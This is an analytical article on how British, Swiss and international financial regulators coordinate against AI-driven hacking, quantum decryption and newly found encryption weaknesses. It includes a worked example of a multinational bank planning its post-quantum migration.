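The Council brings regulators together with senior people from financial firms and infrastructure providers to agree on priorities for the whole sector. Such a body is useful because the migration has to cover market infrastructures, lenders and cloud companies, and no bank can complete its part until the others have done theirs.

Unlike migration plans, the contingency plans that regulators wanted set out what staff should do the morning after someone publishes a practical attack. A plan might list which connections to close and which links can switch to AES keys that the bank delivered by courier in advance. Such plans are most useful against a sudden mathematical discovery.

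On 1 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that Anthropic's lattice result posed no practical threat to the new standards, and kept its migration targets of 2028, 2031 and 2035. The next day, after the American advisory, it called for "urgent action in line with NCSC timelines" but did not change the dates. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the stability of the whole financial system, had already said that the most important firms should move faster than those timelines, but no authority has published a faster timeline.

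These messages don't contradict each other, but they are hard to act on because a bank can't base a budget on a call to move "faster". The 2031 target is also inexact. Business Quarter gives it as the end of 2031, but also reports NCSC advice that organisations with valuable information or complex systems should prioritise migration ahead of January 2031, almost a year earlier.

### What security agencies can't pass on

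Moloney thought quantum-powered decryption was awkward for the FSB because governments treat it as a national security issue. The undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are a good test of his claim, although the companies found them through AI research, not with a quantum computer.

It isn't public whether Braddick or the Bank of England knew which algorithms were affected when they spoke to banks. If they knew, secrecy rules probably prevented them from telling the banks. Otherwise, they were asking for contingency plans without knowing which failure was most likely. Either way, a bank would learn that it should hurry, but not what to replace first.

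The problem is worse at the FSB, because American and Chinese authorities both sit in its Plenary. If the NSA described a weakness there, Beijing would learn of it too. Chinese law may also limit what China's members can share. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and has barred people from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

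Agencies within one government can also have conflicting interests, since the same flaw can help one agency spy and expose the banks another agency supervises. The best-known case is a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA used for years to break into foreign computers. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, after hackers had stolen the NSA's tool. In May, criminals or state hackers used the flaw to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals and reached about 150 countries. The flaw was a programming mistake, and anyone who had installed the patch was safe. But if a government kept quiet about a weakness in an encryption method, its allies would have no patch to install when the secret got out.

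The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw it has found. Under the charter published in 2017, the Treasury takes part and can speak for American banks, but foreign finance ministries have no seat. Britain has a similar tension because the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications. The people who warn British banks therefore work for an organisation that could also use a software flaw to gather intelligence, though this doesn't make their advice unreliable.

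The evidence supports Moloney most strongly on this point. Bank supervisors can agree on what a good inventory looks like, but they can't decide on their own to share information that belongs to someone else.

### Suppliers and AI developers

Supervisors have made more progress in overseeing suppliers. FCA head Nikhil Rathi said on 1 December that more than 40% of the cyber incidents firms reported to it in 2025 involved a third party, according to YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026). In July 2026 the Treasury designated four global cloud providers as critical third parties, the first under the British regime. It later added five more suppliers, including Bloomberg and BlackRock Financial Management. Regulators can now collect information from these companies and test their resilience.

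Two outages that autumn, neither reported as an attack, showed why this matters. On 20 October a power failure in Google Cloud's London region disrupted Revolut, HSBC, Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. On the evening of 12 November Microsoft's email and messaging services failed and stayed down into the next day.

*Finma warns against overly generous mortgage lending and new AI risks* (2026) reports that Stefan Walter, director of the Swiss regulator FINMA, wanted more attention to how risks depend on and reinforce one another. The same news site was also reporting that intruders had broken into a software repository at Avaloq, whose customers are mainly private banks.

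The new powers cover the services that suppliers sell to banks, which leaves a large gap around AI developers. Neither the suppliers that YAC News names nor the 19 on the EU's list include a specialist AI developer. Even if Anthropic sold nothing to a British bank, its models could find a flaw in that bank's software or in the mathematics behind its encryption. Designating Anthropic as a supplier would be an odd way to address that risk. Financial supervisors depend on governments to set conditions for releasing models, and on AI developers to report what they find.

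### Advice and the instinct to delay

Most of the messages banks have received are recommendations, and Rathi's speech gave evidence of how firms respond to recommendations. The FCA and the Ministry of Defence had run an exercise called the Defence, Security and Resilience Lab for about 120 leaders from finance, government and defence. In the scenario, an attacker sent false satellite navigation signals across a region, damaged several subsea cables and launched a cyberattack on a cable landing station.

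When the attack began, many of the plans firms had drawn up separately failed. Firms also said they wanted more certainty about threats before spending more on their defences. Rathi called this an instinct to delay and compared it with March 1939, when the minister in charge of air raid precautions complained that British employers were waiting for the government to set out their responsibilities.

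Waiting can be sensible for an individual firm. A bank that spends £100 million on new encryption this year may have to redo some of the work if a standard changes, while a competitor that waits saves the money and can learn from the first bank's mistakes. Even urgent advice leaves that advantage in place, but a binding deadline removes most of it because every firm has to spend.

But this obstacle is only partly international. The FSB can't bind anyone, but the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can recommend that the PRA and the FCA act, and they must either comply or explain publicly why not. The PRA could then write a rule for British banks without waiting for other countries, so Britain's lack of a binding date is a choice. It may be a reasonable one while NIST prepares a new timetable, since a rule written in December could be out of date by spring.

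### One bank in four countries

A bank has its head office in Zurich, subsidiaries in London and Frankfurt, and a branch in New York. It runs 400 applications that use public-key cryptography, and all four offices share 100 of them. FINMA wants a roadmap by mid-2027 but lets the bank choose its own dates. The EU plans to deal with high-risk uses first, by 2030, while Britain plans to start with priority systems, by 2031. Both aim to finish by 2035. The US has set no date for private banks.

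Frankfurt classifies 40 of the shared applications as high-risk, and London classifies 60 as priorities. Thirty are on both lists, so the group has 40 + 60 − 30 = 70 applications to migrate first. It can satisfy both countries by migrating all 70 by the end of 2030.

Suppose the bank starts work in January 2028. It has to migrate 50 applications a year to finish all 400 by the end of 2035. At that pace it will have migrated 150 by the end of 2030, more than twice the 70 it needs by then, so the conflicting dates cause no trouble as long as it does the work in the right order.

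A bank that migrates 20 applications a year will have migrated 60 by the end of 2030, ten too few, and won't finish until the end of 2047. If the EU and Britain agreed on the end of 2031 for urgent systems, the slow bank would meet that deadline but miss the last one by 12 years. Real applications differ in difficulty, and the urgent ones are often the hardest, but the example suggests that a bank's pace matters much more than the differences between national timetables.

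Secrecy is a bigger problem for this bank. Suppose that in 2029 American officials tell the head of security in New York, who holds a clearance, that an elliptic curve in a shared payment application is no longer safe. She isn't allowed to tell her colleagues in Zurich, who run the application. She can ask them to replace the curve urgently without saying why, but they may well refuse if that would delay a system FINMA has asked about. She can't make the change in New York alone, because both ends of a connection have to use the same method. If FINMA and the PRA had received even just the name of the curve, all four offices could have acted together.

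### Are the tools missing, or are banks not using them?

The British government disputes that authorities are behind. On the day Moloney spoke, a spokesperson for Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the NCSC "has been ahead of this risk" and that the government was already acting, The Jerusalem Post reported. Burnham's office agreed with the NSA that AI advances significantly threatened encryption, but said the risk wasn't immediate or widespread. The office expected banks, phone makers and browser companies to make the changes, and told the public to keep their devices up to date.

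There is a good case for this view. NIST published the replacement standards in 2024, and the NCSC set its three dates in March 2025, before Gidney published his lower estimate for breaking RSA-2048. FINMA could ask for roadmaps under Switzerland's existing rules. A bank can make an inventory, question its suppliers and replace old keys without an agreement between the US and China. If most institutions in FINMA's survey still had no measures planned, the obvious conclusion is that they didn't follow good advice.

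The Swiss authority seems to agree. On 3 December it told institutions to "plan the migration to quantum-safe encryption in advance", again citing missing action plans. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, stressed that business plans must include the necessary investment, but neither he nor the Swiss authority was asking for new powers.

This reading is mostly right about the quantum threat, but it understates supervisors' share of the blame. The necessary work is well understood, and the worked example shows how much depends on a bank's pace. Banks failed to carry out that work, but their supervisors were also slow to check. FINMA's general rules were in force long before it surveyed institutions about quantum risk in late 2025, and a rule that covers a risk does little if nobody asks about it. Being "ahead" with advice also achieves little if few firms act on it.

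The view is less convincing for AI-driven hacking. Many of the remedies are familiar, as the CBEST tests showed, but the threat can change between inspections. Rathi said in June that traditional rule-making won't work in every area because AI is evolving faster than regulatory and legislative frameworks, according to MLex's *AI’s rapid evolution forces regulatory rethink, FCA chief Rathi says* (2026). He said the FCA was rethinking how it supervises firms and gathers intelligence, which suggests it doesn't think its existing methods are enough.

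It is weakest for mathematical discoveries. The NCSC's dates allow for a gradual move while quantum computers improve, but a weakness that ordinary computers could exploit might not leave that much time. The request for contingency plans suggests British regulators also saw this gap, since a bank that was sure to finish its migration in time would have little need for one.

| Threat | What authorities already have | What is mainly missing |
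|---|---|---|
| AI-driven hacking | Penetration tests, recovery limits and new powers over suppliers | Supervision that keeps up with the models |
| Quantum decryption | Replacement standards, target dates and general risk rules | Work by banks, and supervisors who check it |
| Mathematical discoveries | Advice on crypto-agility and contingency plans | Information about what is weak |

Moloney and the British government are therefore partly talking about different threats. The only example Moloney is reported to have given, quantum-powered decryption, is the threat for which the shortage of tools is least severe.

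### What closer coordination could look like

The easiest improvement would be a common message. At the start of December a British bank heard from its supervisor, its central bank, its cyber centre and its government within three days. One page signed by all of them, listing which systems to change first and by when, would have been more useful. At the international level, the FSB could agree on such a page with the Basel Committee, IOSCO and CPMI, and each supervisor could send it to its own firms. This would need no new powers, and Moloney was asking for something close to it. However, the page would be much less useful if security agencies withheld the facts that firms need most.

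Shared incident data would help mainly with AI-driven hacking and supplier failures. The FCA knows how many of its firms' incidents involved a third party. If other authorities counted the same way, they might find that the same supplier was involved in incidents in both Britain and Germany. The FSB's common reporting format, FIRE, could make that comparison possible, but it is voluntary, and no published results yet show that it has revealed a cross-border attack.

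Joint exercises have produced clearer results. In the exercise with the Ministry of Defence, firms understood their own weaknesses but were less confident about spotting the ones they shared with competitors, such as cable routes, satellite systems and the precise time signals that trading relies on. Afterwards, the FCA asked firms to check whether their backups would still work if everyone switched to the same provider at once. If ten banks named the same backup provider and it had spare capacity for only three, each bank could test the switch on its own and pass, but seven would have no backup if all ten needed it on the same day.

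Cross-border exercises are harder to learn from. In April 2024 the G7 Cyber Expert Group had 23 financial authorities rehearse their response to a large cyberattack on market infrastructures and firms in all seven countries. The public announcement described the scenario but not how well the authorities had coped. A list of failures would help attackers, but authorities outside the G7, which include most FSB members, could have used at least a summary of what went wrong.

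Formal links between supervisors and cyber centres are the most important step for threats to encryption, and Britain already has one. The Financial Policy Committee can base recession stress tests on data from past recessions, but it has no such history for cyberattacks. Finadium reported that the committee therefore planned to rely on experts with up-to-date intelligence, such as the NCSC, to judge how severe the scenario should be. A supervisor can use intelligence in this way without sharing any of it with the banks. Firms that couldn't show they would restore services in time would have to agree on a plan to fix the problem.

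Other contacts are looser. Popowicz (2026), in *Ex-intelligence chief warns central banks to be vigilant*, reported that David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, had told a Bank of England conference in November that attempts to destabilise the financial system were increasingly likely. Central bankers can hardly plan around such a general warning, and they need a serving official who can call them when something specific happens. Press accounts of the Systemic Resilience Council mention regulators, financial firms and infrastructure providers but don't say whether the NCSC has a seat, though its absence would be strange.

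Intelligence agencies already share parts of secret reports by writing a shorter version below a "tear line", which readers may pass to people without a clearance. For a weak encryption method, the shorter version could name the algorithm and give a date to stop using it, without revealing the attack. Naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look, so agencies might first give firms a few weeks' private notice. The technique would also fail whenever a government preferred to exploit the weakness. Still, it would have helped in early December, when the companies, the NSA and the White House all wanted organisations to act and outsiders had to guess which curves were affected.

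Andrew Bailey is probably in the best position to propose a procedure for passing on warnings. He chairs both the FSB and the Financial Policy Committee as Britain takes over the G20 presidency, and the FSB's Charter lets him invite cyber centres to Plenary meetings even though they can't be members. In its October letter to him, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), HM Treasury wrote that effective collaboration with British authorities and international partners "will be vital" to dealing with risks from AI and other new technology. It also told him that British regulation must stay internationally competitive and shouldn't unduly constrain investment. A warning procedure would cost banks very little, so it may be easier to agree on than a common deadline.
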